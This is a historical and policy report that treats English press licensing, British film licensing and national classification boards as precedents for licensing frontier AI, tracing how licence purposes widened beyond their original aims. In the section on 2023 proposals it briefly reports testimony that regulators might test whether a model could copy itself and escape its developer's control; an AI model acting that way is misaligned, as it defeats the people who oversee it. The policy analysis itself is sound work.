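# Press licensing and film classification boards as precedents for licensing frontier AI

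## What was the licensing of publication, and why is it brought up about AI?

Licensing of publication is a rule that nobody may print, show or sell a work until an official has approved it. England had such a system for printed books, with interruptions, until 1695, and many countries still have one for films. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the head of at least one leading AI company have proposed licences for the most capable AI models, and in 2026 a system of official approval took shape in the United States. Supporters want an AI licence to verify that a model is safe, for example that it will not give a novice working instructions for a weapon. The press licence existed to keep certain opinions out of print, and it is brought up because a permit created to check safety might over time become a control on what people may say. This report uses "drift" to mean the gradual widening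 of a licence's purpose or criteria beyond those for which a government created it.

### Licences and what they could gate

A licence is official permission that a person must hold before an act is lawful. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Registration requires only that a printer or developer tell the authority who they are and what they are making, and the authority cannot refuse. A voluntary rating, such as the label an industry body puts on a film, informs the audience, but unrated work remains lawful. Under liability after the event, the publisher can go ahead, but a court may impose punishment or damages if the work does harm. These categories can overlap in practice. A registrar who can delay an entry for as long as he likes has something close to a licenser's power, and the House of Commons made roughly that complaint about the book trade's register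 in 1695.

Prior restraint is a government order, or a rule requiring permission, that stops expression before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. Examples include a requirement to get a licence before publishing and a court order forbidding a newspaper to run a story. Classification is an official decision that assigns a work to an age or access category, or to none. In many countries nobody may legally show a work without a category, so classification can have the same effect as licensing.

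A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which in practice nobody can undo. With hosted access, users query a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can switch it off.

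A licence could apply at four points. A developer might need permission to begin the training run, to use the finished model inside the company, to offer hosted access to customers, or to release the weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the American legal obstacles to such rules, concentrates on training, weight release and hosted access. Internal use matters too, because a company can use a powerful model without giving outsiders access. The comparison with the press is weakest for training and internal use, where there is no audience yet. It is closest for the release of weights, where revoking a licence would also have the least effect. A regulator who revokes permission for hosted access can have the model turned off, but cannot turn off copies run by people who have already obtained the weights.

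### How English press licensing worked

The Star Chamber, a royal court, controlled English printing by decree until Parliament abolished it in 1641, briefly leaving printing without a regulator. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, Parliament then built up its own controls, urged on by the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. In July 1641 and again in January 1642, it ordered the Company to record the name of anyone who brought in material for printing. In March 1643 the Commons told the Company to seize "scandalous and lying Pamphlets" and arrest the people responsible. Full licensing followed in June, just under two years after the first registration order, and civil war had broken out in the meantime.

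*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, dated 14 June 1643 and reproduced by British History Online, set three conditions for lawfully printing or selling a book or pamphlet. A licenser appointed by Parliament had to approve it, the Stationers' Company had to enter it in its register, and the printer had to put his name to it. Parliament complained in the preamble that people were setting up private presses "in corners" and putting out more pamphlets than anyone could trace, and that members of the trade were pirating the Company's most profitable titles. Parliament was therefore protecting a guild's income as well as religion and government, and it gave the guild much of the enforcement. The Company's master and wardens, with officers of both Houses, could search wherever they thought fit, seize and destroy presses, arrest authors and printers, and break open doors if anyone resisted.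 Prisoners stayed in custody until they had paid the searchers for their trouble and given security for their future conduct.

Parliament assigned licensers by subject. British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* lists twelve for divinity and four for common law. Medical books went to the president and four censors of the physicians' college. The schoolmaster of St Paul's was one of three men who judged philosophy, history and poetry, and the clerk of the Stationers' Company handled small pamphlets. This was a loose form of expert review, but neither the Ordinance nor the list contains a standard for the experts' decisions.

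After the monarchy returned in 1660, the wartime ordinances were treated as void because no king had assented to them. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, writes that Charles II had a secretary of state tell the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a major cause of the recent rebellion. The new licensing bill had royal assent nine days later. Deazley writes that Parliament had, in substance, returned to a Star Chamber decree of 1637.

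The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* assigned books to licensers by subject. The lord chancellor and the senior judges were responsible for law books, the secretaries of state for English history and politics, and the earl marshal for heraldry. Everything else, including divinity, medicine and philosophy, went to the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London, or to the university authorities if the book was printed at Oxford or Cambridge. Prefaces, tables and dedications needed approval along with the main text. An official copy went into a registry so that nobody could quietly alter the book afterwards. The licenser then signed a statement, which the printer had to put at the front of the book. In it he testified that the book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the doctrine or discipline of the Church of England, the state or good morals. He also had to testify to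 whatever else "the nature and subject of the Worke" might require. That last requirement was broad enough that a licenser had little need for new legislation to widen his criteria.

The law controlled the presses as well as the texts. Parliament declared in the preamble that there was no surer means of prevention than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses". Anyone who put up a press or knowingly let a room for one had to notify the Stationers beforehand, as did the carpenter who built it, the smith who forged its ironwork and the founder who cast the type. The penalty for failing to do so was £5. The number of master printers, not counting the king's printers and those of the universities, was to fall to twenty as existing ones died, and the archbishop and the bishop of London would fill later vacancies. Most master printers could keep two presses at a time, and each gave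 a bond of £300 that he would print nothing unlicensed. Parliament also required master printers to take in unemployed journeymen, on the theory that unemployed printers were the ones who printed in secret.

The 1662 cap on presses was a way of controlling content, even though it applied whatever a press printed. Twenty printers whom bishops had chosen, each with £300 at stake, were easier to supervise than an open trade. A licence for training AI models would similarly produce a short list of operators who need the government's goodwill, and much would then depend on what else the government may ask of them.

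The law provided for severe enforcement. Royal messengers with a warrant, or the Stationers' officers with a constable, could search whenever they saw fit. A first offence barred a printer from his trade for three years and a second for life, with fines, prison or corporal punishment in addition. But the guild was an unreliable censor. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663 and licensed many books himself, doubted that the Stationers would police their own trade, and according to Deazley he was on bad terms with them throughout his long tenure.

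Parliament limited the Act to two years. It renewed the Act in 1664 and 1665, let it lapse in 1679 and revived it in 1685. The expiry date mattered because opponents of licensing could end the Act by blocking its renewal, without needing a majority for repeal.

### Milton's case against licensing

The best-known attack on the 1643 Ordinance is *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet that the poet John Milton wrote in 1644 in the form of a speech to Parliament. Milton begins with the history of licensing, arguing that ancient states punished some books but did not license them in advance, and that the English bishops copied the practice from the Inquisition and the Council of Trent, the Catholic church's sixteenth-century council. A bad origin proves little, as Milton partly concedes, and he asks readers only to be suspicious of licensing until he has examined it. He then turns to reading in general, arguing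 that people become virtuous by choosing between good and evil, so a censor who removes the chance to sin also removes the chance to be virtuous.

Milton also argued that licensing was impractical. The Ordinance was failing at its main purpose, since a royalist libel against Parliament still came out every week. To make licensing work, Parliament would have to list and ban offending books already in circulation, read foreign books before releasing them, and employ more officials to cut the bad passages out of useful books. Licensers would need unusual learning and judgement, but nobody with those qualities would want to spend his life reading other people's manuscripts. Milton expected the posts to go to men who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary".

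Milton's last argument was that licensing harms learning. An author who thinks of improvements while the book is in press must return to the same licenser each time, perhaps a dozen times for one book, or publish something worse than he could have written. Even a judicious licenser, in Milton's view, has a commission to pass "nothing but what is vulgarly received already". Milton also expected the controls to spread. He thought a government that fears an unlicensed pamphlet will soon fear every private religious meeting, and will end by treating any gathering of Christians as suspect. He suspected a commercial motive behind the Ordinance too, "the fraud of some old patentees and monopolizers in the trade of bookselling".

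Milton opposed licensing but favoured what would now be called registration and liability after publication. He praised an earlier order under which a printer had only to register a name, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for books that proved mischievous or libellous after publication. He did not challenge the clauses that protected an owner's right to a title, and he would not tolerate "popery, and open superstition", or anything "impious or evil absolutely" against faith or morals.

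Some of Milton's arguments apply to AI better than others. His confidence that truth will beat falsehood in an open contest has little bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a question nobody proposes to settle by debate. His objections to licensers apply much better, since an AI regulator could also struggle to recruit competent examiners, delay every revision, distrust the unfamiliar and suit established firms. His alternative, destroying harmful books after publication, would work less well for model weights. An executioner could burn much of a printed edition, but there is no equivalent way to destroy a file that thousands of people have copied.

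### Why the Act lapsed in 1695

Half a century later, the arguments that ended licensing were mostly about trade. The philosopher John Locke supplied many of them through Edward Clarke, a friend in the Commons. When the Act came up for renewal in 1693, Locke asked Clarke to "have some care of book-buyers as well as all of booksellers". His commentary of the following year defended the "liberty to print", Deazley notes, but Locke directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly over the Latin classics produced expensive and badly printed editions. He thought a perpetual right to print a book was unreasonable and suggested limiting it to 50 or 70 years from the author's death or the first printing.

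A Commons committee recommended renewing the Act in January 1695, but the House rejected this without a division on 11 February. The Lords then put the Act back into a bill for continuing expiring laws. On 17 April Clarke read out eighteen reasons for refusing, recorded in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

Many of the eighteen reasons are commercial. The Commons objected that the Act confined most of the foreign book trade to London, kept qualified printers from working, and forced scholars to buy the Company's faulty editions at whatever price it asked. A smith could be penalized over ironwork even if he did not know its use. The first reason is that the Act had failed. It set no penalty of its own for seditious books, leaving their authors to be dealt with under the common law, but imposed heavy penalties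 in matters that concerned neither church nor state.

Other reasons concern procedure, and anyone drafting a licence today could use them. The Act set no deadline for the bishops to send someone to inspect imported books, so a shipment might rot at the custom-house while its owner was ruined. It set no fee for a licence, "by colour whereof great Oppression may be, and has been, practised". It allowed houses to be searched by day or night, and it exempted one printer, John Streater, by name. It also banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons came nearest to a point of principle in objecting to this, observing that if the Catholic James II had kept his throne, books against popery would have been the offensive ones under the same wording. (The journal has a stray "not" in that sentence, but the meaning is plain enough.)

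None of the eighteen reasons was that people had a right to publish without permission. Deazley quotes the historian J. P. Kenyon's judgement that the Company's hold on the trade persuaded the Commons, "rather than any abstract love of freedom". Kazan, in a University of Chicago thesis, likewise finds that the arguments had changed little by 1695. The political economy in which members heard them had changed, including attitudes to the king's power to grant exclusive privileges and the creation of public credit institutions after 1694. Clarke's committee wrote the list to win over the Lords and may have left out arguments that it thought they would dislike, so the list is better evidence of which complaints could carry a vote than of what each member believed. Ministers tried several times in the following years to revive licensing, but Parliament refused.

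The jurist William Blackstone later stated the general rule. He wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*). He objected that a licenser becomes "the arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points". After publication, the state could still punish writings of a "pernicious tendency", and truth was no defence in a criminal prosecution for libel. *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech* (Bird, 2020) gives the conventional view that Blackstone faithfully summarised the common law, though Americans of the early republic already disputed this. American courts adopted his opposition to previous restraints and have since protected much speech from later punishment as well.

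Blackstone defended punishing the publication of bad books by comparing them to poisons, which a man may keep in his closet but may not publicly sell as cordials. Modern states, however, often require a licence before anyone sells a poison, and people who want licences for AI tend to think a frontier model is more like a poison than a pamphlet.

### The proposals of 2023

Their idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. An IBM executive and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also testified. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Altman suggested the government consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of sophistication. He also wanted internal and external testing before release, with the results made public. Under registration,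 the government would know who was building such models; under licensing, it could also stop them. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing, shows that Altman chose licensing when a senator pressed him for specifics. He described a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He said it might test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

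At the same hearing, one senator asked whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or the atom bomb. Courthouse News reported that Altman hoped for "a printing press moment", provided that government and industry worked together. Nuclear technology is the more common model for licensing, but English governments had also licensed printing.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and enforcement powers. The standards were risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, and monitoring once it was in use. Among the enforcement powers, the paper discussed requiring a licence to develop or deploy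 a model. Regulators granting such a licence would verify that a developer had looked for dangerous capabilities and could control them, without judging political or religious opinion.

An answer from history arrived the same month. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power and might roll back the gains of the Enlightenment. The legal form of the comparison does not belong only to opponents. Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation sound policy, conclude that a rule against releasing weights or offering hosted access without permission would be an "administrative prior restraint", and they expect that courts would probably allow it. (Approval regulation is a system in which a developer must show an agency that a product meets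 a safety standard before proceeding.)

Proponents of licensing frontier AI cite as precedents the American agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, none of which has become a censor of opinion. The analogy is imperfect because an aircraft inspector can examine wings and engines, whereas much of the work of testing a language model for safety is reading its output and deciding which answers are too dangerous to allow.

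## How did a British fire-safety law become the basis of film censorship?

British cinema licensing is a less reassuring precedent than the licensing of aircraft and reactors. Parliament required cinemas to have a licence in 1909 because film was flammable. Within about fifteen years, councils were using the same licence to decide which films people could see, although Parliament had passed no censorship law.

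### A law about fire

Early film stock was made of nitrocellulose, which is highly flammable. Williams (1997) writes in *The Cinematograph Act of 1909* that film could catch fire within four or five seconds if it jammed in the projector, and that the gas used to light many projectors was also a hazard. A fire at a charity bazaar in Paris in 1897 killed perhaps 140 people. Ten years later, a film caught fire at Newmarket town hall and one woman died.

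The London County Council had its own fire rules from 1898, which eventually specified the size of the windows in the projectionist's box. But it could enforce them only where a show needed a licence under an eighteenth-century law on disorderly houses. A cinema needed a licence if it had a pianist but not if it used a mechanical piano. Walter Reynolds, the council's expert on the subject, complained that hundreds of unlicensed premises in London were showing films without proper protection, and he campaigned for a national law.

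Ministers presented the bill only as a fire measure. When the Home Office minister Herbert Samuel introduced it in April 1909, he spoke only of fires and panics, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates. The home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told the Commons in August that the whole object of his regulations would be to stop danger. In the same debate, the Irish member T. M. Healy recalled films of policemen beating a Member of Parliament, which Conservatives had disliked. He said the home secretary would only have to make regulations against "seditious cinematograph exhibitions" (Hansard, 1909). Healy was mostly mocking the bill, and the power to make regulations was not the one that led to censorship.

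The long title of the Cinematograph Act 1909 called it an Act "to make better provision for securing safety", and section 1 let the home secretary make regulations for that purpose. Section 2, which did not mention fire, let county councils license "such persons as they think fit" and impose whatever "terms and conditions" and "restrictions" they chose, subject to the home secretary's regulations. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v. Greater London Council, Ex parte Blackburn and Another* (1976), Lord Justice Stephenson observed that home secretaries had used their power only for safety, apart from rules about children, while councils had used theirs more widely.

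### Sundays, shareholders and children

The Act took effect on 1 January 1910. In February the London County Council ordered cinemas to close on Sundays, with a possible exception for charity shows. Cinema owners had already formed a defence league, partly because they could see councils treating the Act as a Sunday closing law. One company opened anyway, and in *London County Council v Bermondsey Bioscope* (1911) the judges ruled for the council, holding that a licence condition could concern matters other than safety as long as it was not unreasonable.

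This changed less than it might seem, because older law already made Sunday film shows illegal. But a council's licence conditions no longer had to relate to fire safety. The Kinematograph Year Book (1935), a trade annual, cites rulings from 1911 and 1915 as authority that Sunday closing applied even to cinemas using non-inflammable film. An exhibitor who stopped using flammable nitrate film did not need a licence, but if he held one, he was still bound by its conditions.

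A wartime case moved licensing further from fire safety by allowing a council to refuse a cinema company because of who owned it, however fireproof its projection boxes were. In 1915 the London County Council refused a company a licence because several of its directors and most of its shareholders were enemy aliens, and the court upheld the refusal, according to the Kinematograph Year Book (1944).

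Judges did once try to confine the Act to its subject. In *Theatre de Luxe (Halifax) v Gledhill*, also in 1915, a licence condition barred children under ten after nine at night and required those under fourteen to bring a parent or guardian. Two of the three judges struck it down because they saw no connection between the welfare of children and the use of a building for showing films. The third, the future Lord Atkin, thought a condition valid if it was reasonable, concerned the use of the premises and served the public interest.

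Atkin's view prevailed. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses, Limited v. Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), a cinema challenged a council's rule against admitting anyone under fifteen on Sundays. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, said the Halifax majority had read the licensing power much too narrowly. The case arose under a later Act on Sunday opening, but the licensing authorities were the same and the power to attach conditions was just as general. Greene noted that Parliament had set no limit on the conditions and provided no appeal, so a court could intervene only if the council had considered the wrong things or reached a decision that no reasonable authority could have reached. English courts later applied this very lenient test to public bodies of every kind.

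### The trade sets up its own censor

Councils also began to control the films themselves, at first haphazardly, so a distributor could face a different standard in every town. According to Graves in *Morality and the Movies*, the London County Council banned a film of the black American boxer Jack Johnson fighting James J. Jeffries in July 1910. In October 1911 Blackburn's council made cinema owners submit their programmes to the chief constable.

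The film industry responded in 1912 by founding the British Board of Film Censors. The industry wanted uniform decisions and hoped to avoid a state censor, as The Bioscope's *What the censor saw* (2012) explains. The Board's first president, George Redford, had previously censored stage plays. The Board was funded by fees from the companies whose films it examined. It had no legal powers, so its certificate counted only where a council chose to honour it. Cole's *The British Board of Film Censors* reports that by 1914 between forty and fifty councils required the Board's approval for films shown in their cinemas.

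In 1916 the Board's second president, T. P. O'Connor, gave an inquiry a list of forty-three grounds for cutting a film, which the BBFC, as the Board is now known, reproduces in its history. Many are unsurprising, such as nude figures, cruelty to animals and excessive drunkenness. But the list also includes "references to controversial politics", "relations of capital and labour", and stories that showed British officers in India in an odious light. In 1926 the Board refused Sergei Eisenstein's *Battleship Potemkin*, a film about a revolution, as Bolshevist propaganda. The London and Middlesex councils then used their powers under the fire-safety law to keep it out of cinemas in and around the capital, officially because of its violence.

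Councils wanted to rely on the Board, and the courts had to decide how far they could do so. In 1916 judges upheld a licence condition against indecent films but struck down one that let any three magistrates veto a film. Another decision that year upheld a ban on showing any film the licensing authority objected to. The Kinematograph Year Book warned that the owner of a film, as distinct from the owner of a cinema, apparently had no adequate remedy. The courts were reviewing the terms of a licence for a building, and the distributor was not the licensee.

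In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the judges held that a licence condition forbidding any film without the Board's certificate was invalid because it delegated the final decision to an outside body. One of them, Mr Justice Sankey, suggested that the council could avoid this by reserving the right to allow a film itself. The London County Council adopted a rule of that kind in December 1921. Apart from newsreels, cinemas could show no uncertificated film "unless the licensee obtains the express consent of the Council in writing" (London County Council, *Censorship of cinematograph films*, 1929). The Home Office recommended London's conditions to other councils in 1923, and a court upheld the arrangement in *Mills v London County Council* in 1924.

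Councils kept the final say over films but rarely overruled the Board. In a 1934 parliamentary answer, recorded in Hansard as *Cinematograph films (London censorship)*, the home secretary said that over three years the London council had allowed five films the Board had rejected. By 1976 the council's successor, the Greater London Council, acknowledged that it had never banned a film the Board had passed. The legal safeguard against delegation gave a few distributors a second hearing, but for most films a private office funded by the industry made the decision, and cinemas that ignored it risked losing their licences.

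By the early 1950s cinemas had almost stopped using inflammable film, but instead of abolishing the licence, Parliament extended it to non-inflammable film, as Terra Media's *The Cinematograph Act 1952* records. Parliament also replaced "securing safety" in the title of the 1909 Act with "regulating". Councils now had a duty to keep children out of films designated unsuitable by the council or by "such other body" as the licence named, which was understood to mean the British Board of Film Censors. This was the first time Parliament had required any content control under the cinema licence, some forty years after councils had started it.

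### Did councils want control of films from the start?

The Independent's *On this day* describes the episode as "a classic case of mission creep", and Williams treats control over programmes as an unintended result of the Act. Another reading is that the London County Council used fire safety as a pretext.

The best evidence for it is an interview from February 1909, before the bill was published. A trade paper asked Reynolds whether the council could control the nature of the entertainments. He replied that stopping doubtful shows was a job for the police, but that when licences came up for renewal, the council would certainly have the power "to refuse them to places that had presented undesirable shows". In a longer version that Graves quotes, Reynolds added that knowledge of this power would help in "securing a high class of entertainment". He had also told another paper that the cost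 of the safety rules was an advantage, because it would put the "rapacious penny gaff owners", who ran the cheapest shows, out of business.

The council had also sent a deputation to ask for the bill, according to a September speech in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1909). In the August debate, a member acting for the council tried to extend the licence to all cinematograph shows, whether or not the film could burn.

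However, that amendment had a respectable safety argument. Programmes changed constantly, and an official could hardly test every reel to check whether the exhibitor was telling the truth about it. The member withdrew the proposal when others objected. The council's conduct after 1910 also fits badly with a plan to censor. By its own 1929 account, it put no conditions about film content in its licences until 1916 and only investigated complaints. From then until 1921, its only condition on content concerned films likely to subvert public morality. In 1916 it said it wanted the government to set up an official censor whose decisions councils would accept. The cinema owners' own association had also asked the council several times to ban uncensored films.

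This is the council's own account, and it is hard to reconcile with the fight film of 1910 unless the council acted against that one film without changing its licences. Even so, a council that had sought the Act in order to censor films would probably not have waited six years to write a rule. Most likely, Parliament did not intend the licence to control programmes, but the council's expert saw that it could and was pleased, as he said openly in a trade paper. Neither Samuel nor Gladstone raised the possibility when members debated the bill, and Healy's joke was the closest anyone came to discussing it.

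The drafting probably mattered more than anyone's motives. Parliament tied the home secretary's regulations to safety, and they largely stayed within that purpose. The same Act let councils set conditions but stated no purpose for them, and councils' use of this power spread beyond safety. The comparison is imperfect because a government department and an elected council face different pressures. The Act's long title mentioned safety, but the judges in *Bermondsey Bioscope* and most later cases did not treat it as a limit on the conditions.

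Several other features of the Act helped. Licences normally lasted a year, so an owner who annoyed the council could lose his business at the next renewal. The Act provided no appeal, and it was doubtful whether an owner could challenge a refusal if the council gave no reasons. Many councils delegated licensing to the magistrates who licensed pubs and dance halls, and others delegated it to the committees that supervised the police. These people were used to judging whether a place was respectable, and they judged cinemas the same way.

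The Irish Free State, which had inherited the 1909 Act, showed that a legislature could remove the power over film content from cinema licensing. The Irish Statute Book's *Censorship of Films Act, 1923* (1923) forbids councils to attach any condition about the character of the pictures to a cinema licence and cancels all existing conditions of that kind. The same Act set up a national film censor, so censorship continued, but under a law openly meant for that purpose, which people could debate directly.

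### Video, and a law nobody could enforce

Home video became a problem in the 1980s because cinema licences gave no control over what people watched at home. The Video Recordings Act 1984 made the Board the statutory authority for videos intended for home viewing, and the Board changed "Censors" in its name to "Classification". Its role in cinemas remained unofficial, as Terra Media's *British film and video censorship and classification* explains. Parliament intended the Act to control content, so it is not an example of drift in the wording of a licence. But the Board, which had grown up around a fire-safety licence, was already available when the government wanted a censor for video.

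In August 2009, officials preparing another bill discovered that the 1984 Act had never been enforceable (Petley, 2013, *Full Circle*). A European directive required governments to notify the European Commission of certain draft laws before passing them, and the British government had not done so. Officials had missed the error again in 1993 and 1994, according to MCV's *Age ratings law in disarray*. The police were to stop bringing prosecutions, and shops could temporarily sell adult videos to children without risking prosecution.

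The government notified the Commission in September 2009 and waited until the three-month standstill period ended on 11 December, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. It published a fast-track bill four days later, and Parliament brought the same provisions back into force in 2010. That June the Court of Appeal held that past convictions were safe, according to a case summary from barristers at Brick Court Chambers (2010). For a quarter of a century, the system had operated because people generally believed it was law. The press licensing law had lapsed in 1695 after a long argument about whether to keep it, but ministers in 2009 treated the gap as a technical fault and hurried to close it.

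### How the Board became less strict

The Board's criteria narrowed a great deal over the century, but its statistics are a poor guide to when. In 1931 it refused 34 of 1,308 films and cut another 147, according to Terra Media's *UK feature film classifications*. In 1933 it cut 233 of 1,085, more than a fifth, and in 1941 it refused none and cut 80. Producers may have learned by then what would get through. In later years many film-makers asked for the Board's advice on scripts before shooting, and the figures don't include material that writers dropped at that stage.

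The later numbers do not fall steadily either. Fabric of Folly's *BBFC cutting down on cuts* (2006), a blog post that charts the Board's data, counts 1,770 cut films between 1950 and 1955, when the Board was classifying almost 1,500 films a year. The highest proportion came in 1974, when it cut more than a third of all films released. Film-makers were sending it far more explicit work, and it was cutting some films that it would once have refused outright, so 1974 was hardly its strictest year. In 1975 it saw 417 features and refused 17, then passed five of those after cuts.

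The changes in the Board's criteria are better evidence. After 1948 it replaced O'Connor's approach with three general questions about whether a film would harm moral standards, offend reasonable audiences or affect children. It no longer named politics and labour relations as grounds for censorship. In 1951 it introduced the X certificate, which excluded children under sixteen, so it could approve adult films without treating every viewer as a child. Since 2000 it has published its guidelines and consulted the public about them. The Board cut *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* in 1938 and still thought it more suitable for adults, but in the 1980s passed it uncut for everyone.

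Outside bodies also pushed the Board to relax its standards. In 2000 it went to the High Court to stop its own Video Appeals Committee from allowing seven sexually explicit videos to be sold in licensed sex shops. The court held that the committee was entitled to regard the risk of children seeing them as insignificant. The 1909 Act had offered cinema owners no comparable appeal on the merits. The relaxation had limits. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the Board's refusal of *Visions of Ecstasy*, a film about St Teresa that the Board considered potentially blasphemous.

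Relaxing the rules could also be legally harder than tightening them. In January 1975 the Greater London Council voted by only 50 to 44 against giving up film censorship. It was already using a more lenient test than the Board, and had allowed *More About the Language of Love*, which the Board had refused. A jury then convicted the exhibitors of showing a grossly indecent film. In *Blackburn* (1976) the Court of Appeal held that the council was acting unlawfully, because a licensing authority must not appear to permit what the general law forbids. The judges agreed that the council had no duty to censor films for adults, but if it chose to do so, it had to be at least as strict as the criminal law. Lord Justice Bridge found it "odd" that a power meant for another purpose had become a means of censorship, and odder still that an unofficial board did most of the censoring.

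Today the Board mainly advises on what ages films are suitable for. It reports that it classified 1,315 cinema features in 2025, the most in its history, and used an AI tool to help classify the whole catalogue of the streaming service HBO Max. Netflix rates its own programmes under a partnership with the Board. Councils can still cut, reclassify or ban a film, but Learning on Screen's *BBFC learning from the past* notes that they rarely use this power except for festivals, which often show films months before anyone has submitted them for classification.

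## What have classification boards in South Africa, India, Australia and New Zealand done with their powers?

The British board grew out of a fire-safety licensing law, and councils could overrule it. By contrast, legislatures in South Africa, India, Australia and New Zealand explicitly gave national boards the power to judge content, and a refusal usually amounts to a ban. These boards can be judged by whether they kept to the tests their legislatures wrote, and by how long it took to correct them when they did not.

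| | South Africa | India | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Films and Publications Act 1996, amended 2019 | Cinematograph Act 1952, amended 2023 | Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Act 1995 | Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993 |
| Who appoints | A minister, after consulting the Cabinet | The central government | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice |
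| Main grounds for a ban | Child pornography, war propaganda, incitement to violence, hatred that incites harm, some degrading or extremely violent material | State security, public order, decency or morality, and several others | Content that gravely offends the standards of reasonable adults | Content about sex, horror, crime, cruelty or violence that is likely to injure the public good |
| Appeal | Appeal Tribunal, then the courts | High Court (a tribunal until 2021) | Classification Review Board, then the courts on points of law | Film and Literature Board of Review, then the High Court on points of law |

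### South Africa

South Africa's *Films and Publications Act 65 of 1996* replaced an apartheid-era censorship law. Anyone who distributes or exhibits a film must register with the Film and Publication Board and submit the film to a classification committee. The strictest ratings are "refused classification", "XX" and "X18". The first two prevent distribution, while X18, for explicit sex, mostly confines a film to licensed adult premises. Committees must allow for genuine documentaries and artistic merit. The board must publish its reasons for these three ratings, and a distributor has 30 days to appeal to the Appeal Tribunal.

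The Act declares the board and the tribunal independent, but the minister appoints the tribunal and the council that oversees the board. The council must also consult the minister on its classification guidelines. Members serve for five years, and the minister can dismiss one only after a disciplinary tribunal, which the minister also appoints, has found incapacity, incompetence or misconduct. The current nine-member council dates from September 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *New FPB council members appointed*).

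In South Africa, a 2009 amendment required publishers to submit to the classification board any publication with sexual content that degraded a person, showed disrespect for human dignity or incited harm. Newspapers that followed the press code were exempt, but magazines were not. A publisher who failed to submit a work risked five years in prison, even if the board would have let it circulate freely. Publishers and editors challenged the rule, and the Constitutional Court struck it down as an unjustified prior restraint in *Print Media South Africa and Another v Minister of Home Affairs* (2012).

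The government had argued that the rule protected children. Justice Skweyiya, writing for eight judges, replied that other sections of the Act already criminalised child pornography and exposing children to pornography. Drawing on academic writers, he said that an agency is more likely to restrict a work before publication than afterwards, because stopping it in advance saves the state from having to police and prosecute. The agency also has a mandate and an incentive to classify. Parliament had set no deadline, so information could be out of date before the board released it. And the publisher had to justify the work, whereas in court the person seeking to stop a publication must prove their case.

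Skweyiya thought court orders were a milder way to achieve the same ends. He also suggested letting publishers ask the board for an opinion if they were unsure of the law. Those who didn't ask would publish at their own risk, as Blackstone had recommended. Three other judges agreed with the result but also objected that the criteria were vague. According to a summary by the Constitutional Court of South Africa, they thought even court orders would not be an acceptable substitute while the criteria stayed vague. The lower court had tried to rescue the clause by limiting it to works that "advocate or promote" the sexual conduct in question. The Constitutional Court deleted the clause instead, because publishers would still have needed permission even if it were better drafted.

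After the ruling, distributors still had to submit films, and publishers still had to submit anything that promoted war, violence or hatred, which the constitution does not protect. When Parliament revised the Act in 2019, it told committees to decide on publications "as soon as is possible", but still set no fixed deadline.

For some years the Appeal Tribunal mostly corrected the board for being too strict. In October 2012 it overturned an age restriction on *The Spear*, a painting of President Jacob Zuma with his genitals exposed (ruling by the tribunal's chairman, Govender, 2012, *FPB Appeal Tribunal overturns 16N classification of The Spear*). The following year the board refused to classify *Of Good Report*, a thriller about a teacher and a schoolgirl that was due to open the Durban film festival. After an uproar and an appeal, the film was quickly rated 16, according to The Conversation's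 *South Africa returns to apartheid era censorship with the banning of Inxeba*.

In 2018 the tribunal instead tightened a rating, for *Inxeba (The Wound)*, a drama about a relationship between two men at a Xhosa initiation school, where boys undergo circumcision and become men. A three-member committee had unanimously rated it 16, for language and sex. On 1 February a traditional leaders' group and a foundation appealed, asking for an age limit of 18 and a finding of blasphemy. The board defended its rating at a hearing on 13 February, using *Fifty Shades of Grey* as a benchmark. The tribunal then rated the film X18, which was harsher than the age limit the objectors had asked for, and ordered it out of public circulation immediately.

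The Film and Publication Appeal Tribunal (2018) described the sex scenes as explicit but of "moderate impact", and found no artistic value in the award-winning film. It said the uproar over the film "cannot be ignored" and listed scenes that could have raised tensions in society. The objectors had cited the strength of feeling, including threats to kill the actors. Public anger and social tension were not part of the legal test for X18, which was whether the film contained explicit sexual conduct and lacked artistic merit. Constitutionally Speaking's *The censoring of the movie Inxeba is an embarrassing legal fiasco* (2018) attributed the decision to homophobia.

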